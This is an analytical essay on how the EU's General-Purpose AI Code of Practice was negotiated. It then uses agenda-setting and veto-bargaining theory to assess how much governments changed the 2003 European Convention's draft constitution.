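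These are mostly developers' concerns, regardless of who raised them in the survey, but the chairs also gave outside researchers some protection. Companies would have to offer free access for legitimate safety research after release and promise not to retaliate against researchers who followed the rules. They also could not store and analyse an assessor's test runs without permission.

The final text still requires outside testing before release, except, as the Future of Life Institute lists, when a model is comparably safe to one already on the market or when the developer has searched for qualified outside testers and found none. A developer whose model is clearly ahead of everything on the market will struggle to use the first exception, so the rule should apply where it matters most. The rule's weak point is that the company makes the initial comparison itself, and the AI Office sees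 the reasoning in a report.

### Copyright, and a few claims to check

The AI Act relies here on an exception in EU copyright law, which allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has reserved the rights. In the first draft, companies would "ensure that they have lawful access" to protected works. The second draft required only "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure this. Copyright holders thought the change lowered their protection. Other commenters thought the new wording still narrowed the exception, according to COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for wider access to culture. COMMUNIA itself said the law arguably requires companies only to avoid illegal means of access, not to check in advance that access is lawful.

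Companies also disliked a duty to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft complained that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft reduced this duty to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about such datasets, and the final copyright chapter has no measure on them. Of the provisions described here, this is the clearest case of companies getting what they wanted.

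The record on model output is more mixed. The third draft had companies promise "reasonable efforts" to reduce copyright-infringing output, but it also required them to forbid infringing uses in their terms and conditions, except for open-source models. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore overstates the change when it reports that the promise replaced a ban on infringing uses. The final text is firmer on this point than the third draft, since signatories promise technical safeguards to prevent infringing output.

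The chairs identified providers as the source of a request in only a few places. One concerned a yearly check on whether a company was following its own safety framework. "Many stakeholders, in particular providers" had complained of paperwork with little benefit, so the chairs removed the check as a separate exercise in the third draft. A company would still have to say whether it had followed the framework whenever a major change forced it to update its report on a model.

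An earlier deletion may matter more. The first draft required companies to send the AI Office the same safety reports they used for their own decisions. Some commenters warned that lawyers would then insist on approving internal research in advance. This is a serious objection, and the chairs dropped the rule in the second draft, asking instead for the reasoning behind the decision to release a model. Without the rule, though, the AI Office will find it harder to tell whether it has read the same assessment as a company's executives.

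### Who had the drafters' ear

From the start, the companies whose models the code would cover had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory found that fifteen of the companies on the reported invitation list, nearly half, were American. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend, and participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never received the promised minutes.

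Everyone else took part through the working group meetings and plenaries. Participants submitted questions beforehand through an online tool where others could upvote them, and the AI Office usually took the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or type comments, though they could react with emojis. Sometimes the deadline for requesting a speaking slot passed before the document under discussion was available. The European Writers' Council could not get a full list of participants, so its secretary general wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

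Campaigners had long asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft. According to the free-speech group Article 19, the organisers then told them that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders left the process. Other groups stayed because they feared the text would get worse without them, although staying also lent it legitimacy.

The two campaign groups also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office. Wavestone had worked for Microsoft and won one of its partner awards. Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of several large technology companies, and those companies were paying members of the think tank CEPS. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the campaigners took this in June 2025 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Christoph Demmke, a professor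 of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. The consultants' work was largely administrative, but insiders said it included summarising written comments. There were hundreds of responses and three weeks to read them, so whoever wrote the summaries could influence which arguments the chairs noticed.

That June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more serious charge in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and given them exclusive access to the latest version of the text. If so, those companies could argue over wording that nobody else had seen. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, which gives the claim some weight, but the article does not explain how he and Amin Oueslati knew.

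There is also a case for the process. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers, which was true of the membership list. The drafters needed to know which tests the companies could run. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw a possible compromise, in which the AI Office admitted civil society without being obliged to and gave providers direct access in return. The chairs repeatedly said they wanted the process to be as transparent and accessible as possible, and they published explanations of their main changes. With the third draft, they planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on other firms' models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The Commission and the AI Office did not respond to Corporate Europe Observatory's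 questions before publication.

Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports the complaint about privileged access, as well as the view that the process was inclusive but too fast and too technical. Most of these problems would have been easy to fix. The AI Office could have published the minutes of the provider workshops and shown everyone each version of the text at the same time.

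### A yes or no from governments

After comments on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025, the chairs published no further draft before the final version on 10 July, more than two months after the legal deadline. This was the least visible part of the process, and the part in which the companies' access mattered most.

The US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, according to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025). The US Chamber of Commerce had objected since the first draft, which Heiber and Torres (2024) called "deeply flawed".

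The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then had to judge whether the code was adequate. They did not reopen the text article by article, as an intergovernmental conference would. If they found it inadequate, the Commission could write common rules of its own. But the duties were due to start on 2 August, three weeks after the code appeared, so a rejection would have left companies with new obligations and no guidance. Both bodies approved the code at the start of August. The Commission did not, at that point, use its separate power to give the code "general validity" throughout the EU. General validity would have made the code the official yardstick for compliance, and Nemitz and Oueslati had pointed out that the Commission could grant it without any company's signature.

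### The right not to sign

Each company then decided for itself whether to sign. A day after publication, Google and Meta were undecided and OpenAI was examining the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models* (2025). By early August about two dozen companies had signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Many of the rest were small European firms. No Chinese developer was on the first list.

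Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The chapter it signed now requires it to explain changes to its safety framework to the AI Office. Zhu found that xAI had not given the public these explanations.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. It called the code overreach, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, as News From The States' *EU's new AI code of practice could set regulatory standard* reports. Early in 2025, when the chairs still had at least one more draft to write, Meta had said it would not sign without significant changes.

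A threat like this had power because the Commission wanted signatures. The technical standards were late, some people wanted to delay parts of the AI Act, and a code that the leading developers rejected would have looked like proof that the law didn't work. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code Is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* describes one result, a grace period for signatories that the Commission first proposed in private meetings with providers. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources thought the drafters were trying to concede just enough to win the companies over. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that measuring success by signatures had given companies their leverage.

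Companies had limited leverage in threatening not to sign the code, because a company that refuses still has to obey the AI Act if it wants to sell in Europe, and it may face closer scrutiny, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). If signatories fell short at first, the AI Office would treat them as acting "in good faith" and help them, according to the law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The companies' industry association still objected that the final text imposed a "disproportionate burden" (CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025)).

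Companies probably used their right to refuse the code to gain flexibility, more on copyright than on dangerous capabilities, where the code kept outside testing. It is hard to tell how much the threat of refusal influenced each concession, because a good argument from the same developer would have led to the same edit.

### Enforcement and revision

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for new models until a year later. It must wait until August 2027 for models already on the market, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The June 2026 postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules did not change these dates.

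Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a new model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover Meta as much as Google. The AI Office can concentrate on whether a signatory is keeping its commitments under the code, but for Meta it first has to decide whether different measures achieve the same result, which takes more work for both sides.

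The AI Office may also encourage updates as the technology changes. But the chairs noted in the third draft that signatories would need to sign any update, so a company could accept the 2025 text and reject a stricter one later. Each revision would give developers another chance to bargain, unless the Commission gave the code general validity or a harmonised standard replaced it.

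## How much power a draft has once governments can change it

The Commission and the member states could only approve or reject the EU code of practice when they received it in July 2025, whereas governments could rewrite any line of the European Convention's constitution when they received it in 2003. Both sets of drafters had *agenda-setting power*, the influence that comes from choosing the text others must decide on, but the code's drafters had more. A draft's power depends on whether governments can amend it, how many of them must agree, and what happens if they don't.

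### Take it or leave it

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies places in the United States where voters approve local budgets by referendum. An official such as a school superintendent proposes next year's spending, and voters can only accept or reject it, so they compare the proposal with what happens if it fails. If the schools would get nothing, a majority will approve far more spending than it would have chosen. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that the proposer gains more when the alternative is worse for voters.

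They illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the condition of the old bridge doesn't affect the best size for the new one. But if the department controls the proposal, it can get a more expensive bridge approved when the old one is in worse condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters will approve a new one even if all of them would have preferred a cheaper one.

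Before 1987, an Oregon school district whose voters rejected its budget proposal often fell back to very little money or none. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that the safety net sharply limited districts' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with a low one. This is fairly good evidence for the theory, because the consequence of a no vote changed while officials kept their control of the proposal.

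A parliament asked to ratify a treaty is in much the same position as those voters. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) includes such treaties among its examples of this kind of bargaining. A government that rewrites a convention's draft therefore also takes over the convention's agenda-setting power, because its parliament can only accept or reject the government's version.

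### The default and the right to amend

The *default* is what applies if the negotiators fail to agree. For a new subject, it is usually no international rule. For the governments that met after the European Convention, it was the Nice Treaty. The default can also be the draft itself, if the parties have agreed in advance that it will take effect unless they reject it. In World Trade Organization disputes, for example, a panel ruling that neither side appeals takes effect unless the members reject it by consensus, so the winning side can block a rejection.

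*Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) calls anyone who must agree to a change a *veto player*, and calls the set of outcomes that could replace the default the default's *winset*. If the others can only accept or reject a proposal, whoever writes it can pick the outcome in the winset they like best. Writing the proposal gives them less power when the winset is small. If no change can win agreement, it makes no difference who writes the proposal.

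If governments can amend a draft, its drafters lose most of this choice. Governments can seek the outcome they want, and whoever writes the last version, often the government chairing the talks, makes the final proposal.

### A worked example

Suppose a standard for testing frontier models can have any strictness from 0 (no standard) to 10. Three governments must decide. The lenient government prefers 2, the middle government 5 and the strict government 9. The drafting body prefers 8. Each wants the result to be as close as possible to its own preference, and they all know one another's preferences.

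A government will accept any result that is at least as near to its preference as the default. In Cameron and McCarty's formula, a government that prefers *p* and faces a default of *q* accepts anything between *q* and 2*p* − *q*. The lenient government's preference is 2 points away from having no standard, so it will accept a standard up to 2 points beyond its preference, which is 4.

| Government | Prefers | Accepts if the default is no standard (0) | Accepts if the default is the draft (8) |
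|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 8 |
| Middle | 5 | 0 to 10 | 2 to 8 |
| Strict | 9 | 0 to 10 | 8 to 10 |
| All three | | 0 to 4 | only 8 |

Suppose there will be no standard unless all three governments accept the draft, and they can't change it. A draft at 8 would fail because the lenient government would rather have no standard. The drafting body therefore sends 4, the point nearest to 8 that all three accept.

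If the governments can amend the draft, they still can't go above 4 without losing the lenient government's support, and they won't stay below 2, because all three would gain by moving up to 2. Between 2 and 4, the result depends on which government writes the final text. The lenient government would propose 2, and the others would accept because 2 is better than nothing. Either of the others would propose 4. The outcome would be the same if the drafting body had sent them no draft at all.

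If the draft stands unless all three governments agree to change it, it stays at 8, because the strict government refuses to go lower and the other two refuse to go higher. Any draft from 2 to 9 would also survive. Unanimity makes the default hard to change, which hurts ambitious drafters when the default is no rule but helps them when it is their own text.

International bodies sometimes decide by a majority or supermajority instead, as *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance* explains. If any two of the three governments can amend the draft freely, the result is 5 whatever the draft says. The middle and strict governments will vote to raise anything below 5, and the middle and lenient governments will vote to lower anything above it.

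If the governments can only accept or reject the draft, two of the three must accept it, and rejection means no standard (0), then a draft of 8 passes. The strict government is 1 point from 8 and 9 points from 0, so it votes yes. The middle government is 3 points from 8 and 5 points from 0, so it also votes yes, even though it would much rather have 5. The lenient government votes no and is outvoted.

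The result of 5 depends on there being only one issue. Tsebelis points out that when a majority decides several issues at once, there is rarely a package that beats all the others. The outcome then depends on the order of the proposals and on who controls that order.

Majority voting can make a big difference. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, credits a treaty that extended it in 1987 with allowing the European Community to pass hundreds of laws and complete its single market within five years. The treaty was probably not the only cause, since governments gave up their vetoes partly because they already wanted the single market.

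### Changing the default or the governments

A better default can lead to a weaker new standard. Suppose a standard already exists at 4, and two of the three governments must accept the new draft without changes for it to pass. The middle government prefers 5, so it would rather keep the old standard than accept anything above 6. The drafting body must therefore lower its draft from 8 to 6.

This matters for sunset clauses, which make a rule lapse on a fixed date. Romer and Rosenthal warned that making public programmes justify their budgets from zero every few years might strengthen the agencies that propose those budgets. In the example, if the old standard lapsed before the vote, the drafting body could ask for 8 again. Frontier AI standards will need frequent revision, so whoever drafts the replacements for expiring standards could have a lot of power. But if governments can amend the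 replacement and all must agree, the lenient government could let the old standard lapse and then insist on a weaker one.

Adding more governments doesn't always make agreement harder. Tsebelis shows that a veto player whose preference lies between those of two others adds no constraint. If approval must be unanimous and the default is no standard, adding a fourth government that prefers 6 would leave the take-it-or-leave-it result at 4, while adding one that prefers 1 would cut it to 2. The number of countries that must agree therefore matters less than whether one of them wants hardly any standard.

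### Drafting in the shadow of a later conference

Drafters who know that governments will make the final decision can soften a text in advance. In the example, a body that needs unanimous approval wants 8 but sends 4, giving up half of its aim before any government changes the draft. Scholars call this bargaining "in the shadow" of the later conference. The large states' influence over the European Convention's articles on institutions fits this description.

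Knowing that governments can change a draft can also make drafters more ambitious. Giscard, for example, pressed for a single text that governments would struggle to take apart. Kleine and Risse (2005), in a draft paper called *Arguing and Persuasion in the European Convention*, write that members drafted this text as if it would take effect immediately. Members who wanted to replace the Nice Treaty but would have no veto at the later conference were particularly keen on broad consensus.

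The hope was that governments would hesitate to reopen a published compromise, because they might face criticism or find that other governments wanted to reopen clauses too. When the Convention finished, Giscard urged the EU's leaders not to make substantial changes to its "fragile compromise", which he called the most that could be achieved, according to WWRN's *EU Constitutional Convention Signs Draft*. That November the Italian government, which was chairing the conference, assured the European Parliament that its proposals would not "change the nature" of the draft (Agence Europe's *Draft presented in Naples will not "change the nature" of Convention draft* (2003)). Giscard had good reason to exaggerate how fragile the compromise was, and a government can describe almost any list of changes as limited, but the Italians evidently felt they had to justify departing from the draft.

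Suppose in the example that two of the three governments can amend the draft, but each faces a public penalty for reopening it equal to 1 point of strictness. The middle government now leaves a draft at 6 alone, because it would gain 1 point by restoring 5 and lose 1 point for reopening. It still cuts a draft at 8 down to 5, because it gains 3 points and loses only 1. The penalty therefore helps drafters who ask for a little more than governments would have agreed anyway, but drafters who ask for much more still end up with 5.

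This protection works only if people have seen the draft. The chairs of the EU code published no version between March and July 2025, so nobody had to publicly defend any concession made in those months.

Derek Beach, as reported by Kleine and Risse, argues that the Convention's draft became the default in the governments' negotiations. Every government had a veto, and some, such as Belgium and Germany, preferred the draft, so the others could change it only by credibly threatening to veto the whole treaty. Kleine and Risse reply that the draft was the default only as long as governments agreed to treat it as one, since legally they could still fall back on the Treaty of Nice.

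Beach's point about credible threats holds even if the draft isn't the legal default. In the example, the lenient government can credibly say that it would rather have no standard than 8. The middle government can't, because it prefers 8 to nothing. But failing to agree may cause other problems. Suppose that without a common standard the lenient government's companies would face different rules in every country, and that the government minds this as much as 5 points of strictness. Failure is then as bad for it as a result 7 points from its preference, while 8 is only 6 points away. Its threat is no longer credible, and a take-it-or-leave-it draft at 8 passes unanimously.

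### When the drafters have to guess

Real drafters don't know exactly what each government would accept, and governments have reasons to mislead them. Suppose all three governments must accept or reject the draft as written, the default is no standard, and the drafting body isn't sure whether the lenient government prefers 2 or 3. If it prefers 3, it will accept anything up to 6.

The body can safely send 4, which is 4 points from its own preference. If it sends 6 instead, the result is 2 points from its preference if the government accepts and 8 points away if it refuses. Cameron and McCarty's formula for this choice implies that sending 6 is worth the risk only if the chance that the government prefers 2 is below one in three. At exactly one in three, the average distance from sending 6 is (1/3 × 8) + (2/3 × 2) = 4, the same as from sending 4.

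A government that prefers 3 would therefore want the drafters to think it prefers 2, because it would rather get 4 than 6. In the models that Cameron and McCarty review, the US Congress concedes more after a president threatens a veto, and some presidents threaten to veto bills they would have signed. Drafters face the same problem with companies that can refuse to sign a code. Meta's refusal to sign the EU code suggests its earlier threat wasn't a bluff, but the drafters couldn't know that when deciding what to concede.

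Giving governments seats in the drafting body may help, since they can warn the drafters early about clauses that would keep the text from being adopted, but it also lets them bluff earlier about what they will accept.

A second attempt after a rejection doesn't necessarily help either side. Cameron and McCarty describe a proof that repeated offers lead to the same result as a single one if everyone knows everyone's preferences. When preferences are private, a government may reject a text it prefers to the default in order to seem tougher and get a softer text next time.

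### Measuring the drafters' influence

Counting the clauses that governments left unchanged usually overstates a draft's influence, because a long text contains many clauses that nobody disputes, and some of them may be old. According to König and Slapin's *From Unanimity to Consensus* (2006), the Convention's draft brought all the earlier EU treaties together in one document. Leaving those provisions unchanged would therefore not show that the draft had influenced governments, since they had written the provisions themselves years before.

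Counting also makes cautious drafters look more successful. Suppose the default is no standard, all three governments must agree, and the strict government writes the final text. If the drafting body sends 8, the governments cut it to 4, but if it sends 4, they adopt the draft unchanged. The drafters seem to have lost in the first case and won in the second, even though the final standard is 4 in both.

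Cameron and McCarty make a similar point about vetoes. In their simplest model, Congress never passes a bill that the president would successfully veto, so vetoes never happen, but the president's power to veto still changes the laws Congress passes. Likewise, governments' power to amend a draft may be strong even if they make no amendments. Counting amendments can also overstate that power, if governments reword many clauses without altering their effect.

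A better measure is the *distance moved on disputed clauses*, which is how far the final text moved from the default towards the draft, counting only clauses on which governments disagreed. *The Treaty of Nice, the Convention Draft and the Constitution for Europe* (Yataganas and Tsebelis, 2005) places the final rules for voting among ministers exactly halfway between the Nice Treaty and the Convention's draft, so the draft would score one half on that clause. But a draft that its authors had softened in advance could still score the maximum, so one also needs to know what they originally wanted. Early drafts and members' amendments are probably the best evidence of that.

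The other measure is a comparison with what governments wanted beforehand, which helps to estimate what they would have agreed to without the draft. In the example, governments on their own would reach something from 2 to 4 if they needed unanimity, and 5 if they needed two votes out of three.

| Procedure | Result with the draft | Result without it | Difference the draft makes |
|---|---|---|---|
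| All must agree, no amendments | 4 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| All must agree, amendments allowed | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | none |
| Draft stands unless all agree to change it | 8 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 6 |
| Two of three, amendments allowed | 5 | 5 | none |
| Two of three, no amendments | 8 | 5 | 3 |

If two of three governments can amend a draft freely, they could adopt it word for word because it matches what they would have chosen without it. The drafting body would then have had no influence on the outcome.

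In real negotiations, it is hard to find out what people wanted. König and Slapin used a survey of Convention delegates on 26 reform questions to compare each delegate's position with the outcome. Delegates closest to the Nice Treaty should have done best if the Convention had in effect worked by unanimity, and those closest to the median delegate if it had worked by simple majority. Both kinds of closeness helped, so König and Slapin conclude that consensus meant something between unanimity and simple majority. Delegates from large states did no better than others. Only 90 of the 207 delegates they counted answered the survey, though these included at least one from every participating country.

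They also warn that it is hard to tell power from luck. A delegate may get what she wants simply because most of the others wanted it too, and a drafting body may likewise get its text accepted because governments happen to like it.

Comparing the result with earlier positions also helps to detect persuasion. Kleine and Risse distinguish *bargaining*, through demands and threats, from *arguing*, or giving reasons that may change what others want. If the drafters persuaded the lenient government to prefer 3 instead of 2, a take-it-or-leave-it draft needing unanimity could rise from 4 to 6. Someone who looked only at the government's final position would miss the drafters' influence.

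Kleine and Risse suggest looking for signs of persuasion in agreements that are surprising, that go beyond the lowest common denominator, and that the participants explain with the same reasons. The last sign is the weakest, since governments may also settle on a shared explanation for the press.

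## What governments changed in the European drafts

The second European Convention is the best test of how much a draft matters once governments can rewrite it. Governments received its draft constitution in July 2003 and agreed on a final text eleven months later.

### Deadlock and agreement

The conference opened in October 2003 with 25 governments, including ten whose countries would join the EU the following May. Legal experts tidied up the draft's wording that autumn. Governments argued at first about whether to reopen the draft (König, Daimer and Finke 2008, *The Treaty Reform of the EU*). Most of them disliked the Nice Treaty, which would stay in force if they failed to agree. Spain and Poland had reason to like it because it gave each of them 27 votes among the EU's ministers and gave Germany 29, although Germany had about twice as many people as either.

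The convention wanted to scrap these weighted votes and count states and populations instead. At the December summit Spain and Poland refused, and the talks collapsed. *The Results of the Intergovernmental Conference*, by Dehousse, Coussens and colleagues, mentions other explanations given at the time: the Italian government chaired the talks badly; Britain, facing a possible referendum, insisted on its "red lines"; and Jacques Chirac, the French president, was happy to show how hard it is for 25 countries to decide anything, since he wanted smaller groups of countries to go ahead on their own.

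Negotiators kept most of the bargaining secret, so Tsebelis (2005) relies on press accounts in *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCs*. One German newspaper reported that Italy might offer Spain and Poland either a delay of the new voting rule from 2009 to 2014 or a population threshold above the draft's 60%. Spanish delegates had reportedly suggested 66%, while Germany and France would go no higher than 62%.

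In March 2004, days after the Madrid train bombings, Spanish voters removed their conservative government. According to König and Slapin, Poland could not withstand the pressure alone. The Irish government, which now chaired the talks, found a compromise, and the leaders agreed on 18 June and signed the treaty in October. The final population threshold was 65%, close to the figure attributed to Spain. The draft therefore survived partly because of an election that the convention could not have foreseen.

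### How much of the text they touched

*Consolidated text of amendments to the EU Constitution* (Peers, 2004) sets out the June 2004 amendments article by article, omitting only a few declarations, but does not count them. Comparing their number with the draft's 465 articles would mean little anyway, because the amendments range from a new voting system to changes of a few words. Peers points out that one amendment adds nothing because it puts energy on a list where the convention had already put it.

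König and colleagues count disputed issues instead of articles. They identified 65 issues on which proposals to the convention had conflicted. The signed text changes the Nice rules on 32 of them and keeps the old rules on 33. These counts measure how much the whole process changed the EU's rules, not what governments changed in the draft. On the governments' changes, they say only that a "modest compromise on four reform issues", together with the change of government in Spain, made agreement possible.

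Grevi (2004), in *Light and shade of a quasi-Constitution*, gives the most usable list. Writing for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, five days after the deal, he listed 13 items as "progress" and 15 as "regression". At least three of the 13 concern clauses that, by his account, governments left or restored as the convention had written them, so the governments' changes leaned further toward regression than the totals suggest.

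### Deleted, altered and kept

| Subject | Nice Treaty | Convention's draft (2003) | Governments' text (2004) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority among ministers | Weighted votes, most states and 62% of population | Half the states and 60% of population | 55% of states and 65% of population |
| Tax fraud and cooperation between tax offices | Unanimity | Majority vote in some cases | Unanimity |
| Long-term budget | Unanimity, by custom | Unanimity once, then majority | Unanimity, unless all leaders agree to switch |
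| Choice of commissioners | Governments and president agree on a list | President picks from three names per country | Governments and president agree on a list |
| Common rules on criminal law | Unanimity | Majority | Majority, with an "emergency brake" |
| Head of foreign policy | Two separate posts | One foreign minister | One foreign minister |
| Charter of Fundamental Rights | Not binding | Binding | Binding |
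| Joining the European Convention on Human Rights | No power to join | EU "shall seek" to join, by unanimity | EU "shall" join, by majority |

Governments first removed the Legislative Council, a single group of ministers that the convention had wanted to pass the EU's laws, separately from the groups that carry out policy. Few governments supported the idea, and several insisted on dropping it as soon as the conference opened. Their text still requires ministers to meet in public whenever they debate and vote on a law, which preserves much of the openness that the new body was meant to bring.

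Governments also deleted the proposal for each country to list three candidates, from whom the Commission's president would have chosen. Dehousse and colleagues expected this change to make commissioners more dependent on their national governments. Governments removed the tax provisions because Britain, Ireland and Estonia, among others, would not give up any part of their veto on tax. Under the convention's limited proposal, ministers could have voted by majority only after agreeing unanimously that a measure concerned fraud or cooperation between authorities.

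Governments removed the draft's opening quotation from Thucydides, which describes democracy as power in the hands of the greatest number. Dehousse and colleagues found the removal understandable, since a single country could still block any future change to the treaty.

Several of the changes let one country stop the rest. Under the emergency brake, a government that thinks a proposed criminal law would damage its own legal system can send it to the heads of government, who have four months to respond. If they do nothing, a third of the member states can go ahead without the others. Governments added a similar brake on social security for migrant workers, but without an automatic way for a blocked majority to go ahead. Dehousse and colleagues call this bringing back unanimity "through the backdoor".

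Governments also gave national parliaments a power that the convention had not proposed, even though parliamentarians held most of the convention's seats. The convention had proposed bridging clauses, which would let the heads of government unanimously agree to move a subject to majority voting without a new treaty. The final text lets any one national parliament veto such a move within six months. Grevi called this absurd because it makes the clauses so hard to use, but it was a real gain for national legislators.

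The two assessments disagree about Eurojust, the EU body that coordinates national prosecutors. Grevi thought that governments had restored all the powers in the draft. Dehousse and colleagues compared the wording and found that the convention would have let Eurojust start prosecutions, whereas the final text lets it start investigations but only propose prosecutions.

Governments kept much of the rest, including the single treaty, the EU's single legal personality, the long-term president of the European Council and majority voting on asylum and immigration. They "hardly corrected" the general provisions, according to the European Parliament's *Summary of the Constitution adopted by the European Council* (2004).

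In a few places governments went further than the convention. They required the EU to join the European Convention on Human Rights. They also agreed on a clause, after the convention had failed to, requiring all EU policies to take account of employment and social protection. The convention's draft would have let a closed group of countries cooperate more closely on defence. Although they negotiated in private, governments made this group more open by publishing the conditions for joining, letting the other countries attend the discussions, and allowing ministers to admit new members by majority vote.

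### The arithmetic of the voting rule

Voting among ministers was the most disputed subject and is the easiest to measure. Each of the 25 member states votes yes or no, so there are 2^25, or about 33.6 million, possible combinations of votes. Tsebelis reports how many would pass a proposal under each voting rule. From his counts, one can also work out how often the other 24 states could outvote a particular country.

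| Rule | Combinations that pass | Share of all combinations | Can outvote Spain | Can outvote Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice Treaty | 1,203,736 | 3.6% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Convention's draft | 7,543,799 | 22.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| Governments' text | 3,393,499 | 10.1% | 5.8% | 2.2% |

(The last two columns give the share of the 16.8 million possible votes by the other 24 states that would pass a proposal against that country's wishes.)

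Tsebelis calls the result "close to a 50-50 split" between Nice and the draft, which is a fair summary only on a ratio scale. Passing a proposal became 2.8 times easier than under Nice, and the draft would have made it 2.2 times easier again, so on that scale the final rule is about 56% of the way to the draft. In percentage points, it covers 6.5 of the 18.9 between Nice and the draft, or about 35% of the distance. The ratio scale suits someone who cares how much easier it became to pass a law, while percentage points suit someone who cares how many more combinations could pass one.

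Nice required a majority of the states and 62% of the population, as well as the weighted votes. The final text requires 55% of the states and 65% of the population, so governments made both remaining conditions stricter. The whole improvement on Nice comes from dropping the weighted votes, which was the convention's idea.

Spain recovered much of its power to block decisions. Under the draft, the other member states could have outvoted it in 14.6% of cases, and the final rule cuts that to 5.8%. But the final rule makes Spain more than two and a half times as easy to outvote as Germany, while under Nice the two countries were almost equally hard to outvote. Spain and Poland had delayed the constitution for half a year to defend this privilege, and both lost it.

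These counts treat every combination of votes as equally likely, which is unrealistic because some countries usually agree. Tsebelis has criticised the method himself, but used it here because nobody yet knew how the new members would vote. Grevi adds that ministers rarely vote and never split along the line between large and small countries. The figures are more useful for comparing the rules than for predicting how many laws would pass.

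### Who gained

König and Slapin found that delegates to the convention got outcomes closer to their own positions when those positions were near the Nice rules or the median delegate. They estimated that each step away from either put a delegate about a third of a step further from the outcome. Delegates from the European Parliament and the Commission did no better than the rest, and those from candidate countries did no worse. Caring strongly about an issue helped slightly.

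In the conference, Britain protected its veto on tax and obtained the emergency brakes. The Netherlands and Spain kept their vetoes over the long-term budget. Small countries each kept a commissioner until 2014, and neutral countries obtained a reservation in the clause on mutual defence. After a quarrel with the Commission in November 2003, France and Germany benefited from a weaker procedure against governments that run excessive deficits. Each of these governments had a specific interest and a credible threat to withhold its signature. In the convention, a member with the same interest could only propose an amendment, which the praesidium could ignore.

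Governments still accepted some changes they disliked. König and Finke (2007), in *Reforming the equilibrium*, compared the positions of governments, parliaments and voters on the 65 disputed issues. Governments that preferred the Nice rules were less likely to block a reform when their own parliament or voters favoured it, even in countries that had not announced a referendum. Parliaments seem to have influenced the final text through their governments as well as through their seats in the convention.

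### Two readings of the same amendments

Governments arguably kept nearly everything. König and Slapin write that governments left the draft "relatively unchanged", and Grevi largely agreed, though he also listed setbacks. Dehousse and colleagues thought the result was better than an ordinary conference would have achieved. Their comparison is hypothetical, but the record of ordinary conferences supports it. Two had failed to simplify voting among 15 countries, while this conference, which started from the draft, did so among 25. The arrival of ten new members had also made reform more urgent, so the draft probably wasn't the only reason for the success.

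The other reading is that governments took back what mattered to them. Dehousse and colleagues held this view at the time, concluding that much of the text survived but that governments had substantially reduced its quality. The deletions and alterations mostly concern money, tax, criminal law and appointments, and nearly all of them restore someone's power to block decisions. Governments returned fully to the Treaty of Nice rules on tax and the choice of commissioners.

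The second reading describes the disputed clauses better, although it doesn't fit all of them. The single foreign minister and the binding Charter were large changes, and governments had resisted both in the past. Under the first reading, some clauses that the convention had softened in advance also count as successes. For example, the convention left tax rates and most of foreign policy under unanimity, so governments had no need to amend those clauses.

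Dehousse and colleagues expected future treaty changes to follow the same pattern, with a convention taking two steps forward and governments taking one back.

### After the referendums

Eleven governments announced referendums on the constitution, more than on any earlier treaty. On 29 May 2005, 55% of French voters rejected it, and three days later almost 62% of Dutch voters did the same. Seven other countries stopped their ratification. By early 2007, 18 of the 27 member states had ratified, including Bulgaria and Romania, which had just joined.

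König and colleagues see a weakness of the convention method here, because it focuses everyone on the next conference of governments rather than on the voters who decide afterwards. They used opinion surveys to estimate what voters wanted in the eight countries that still planned a referendum. In all eight, the typical voter seemed to prefer the constitution as a whole to the Nice Treaty but disliked the smaller Commission and the new voting rule. These are rough estimates, because few people answer survey questions with a treaty in mind.

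The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik argued that the constitutional project had collapsed and that the Treaty of Nice was good enough. Nicolas Sarkozy, then a candidate for the French presidency, proposed a "mini-treaty" with only ten of the reforms. The German government, which chaired the EU in the first half of 2007, wanted to keep most of the constitution's substance. In June the leaders agreed on detailed instructions for a new treaty without calling a convention.

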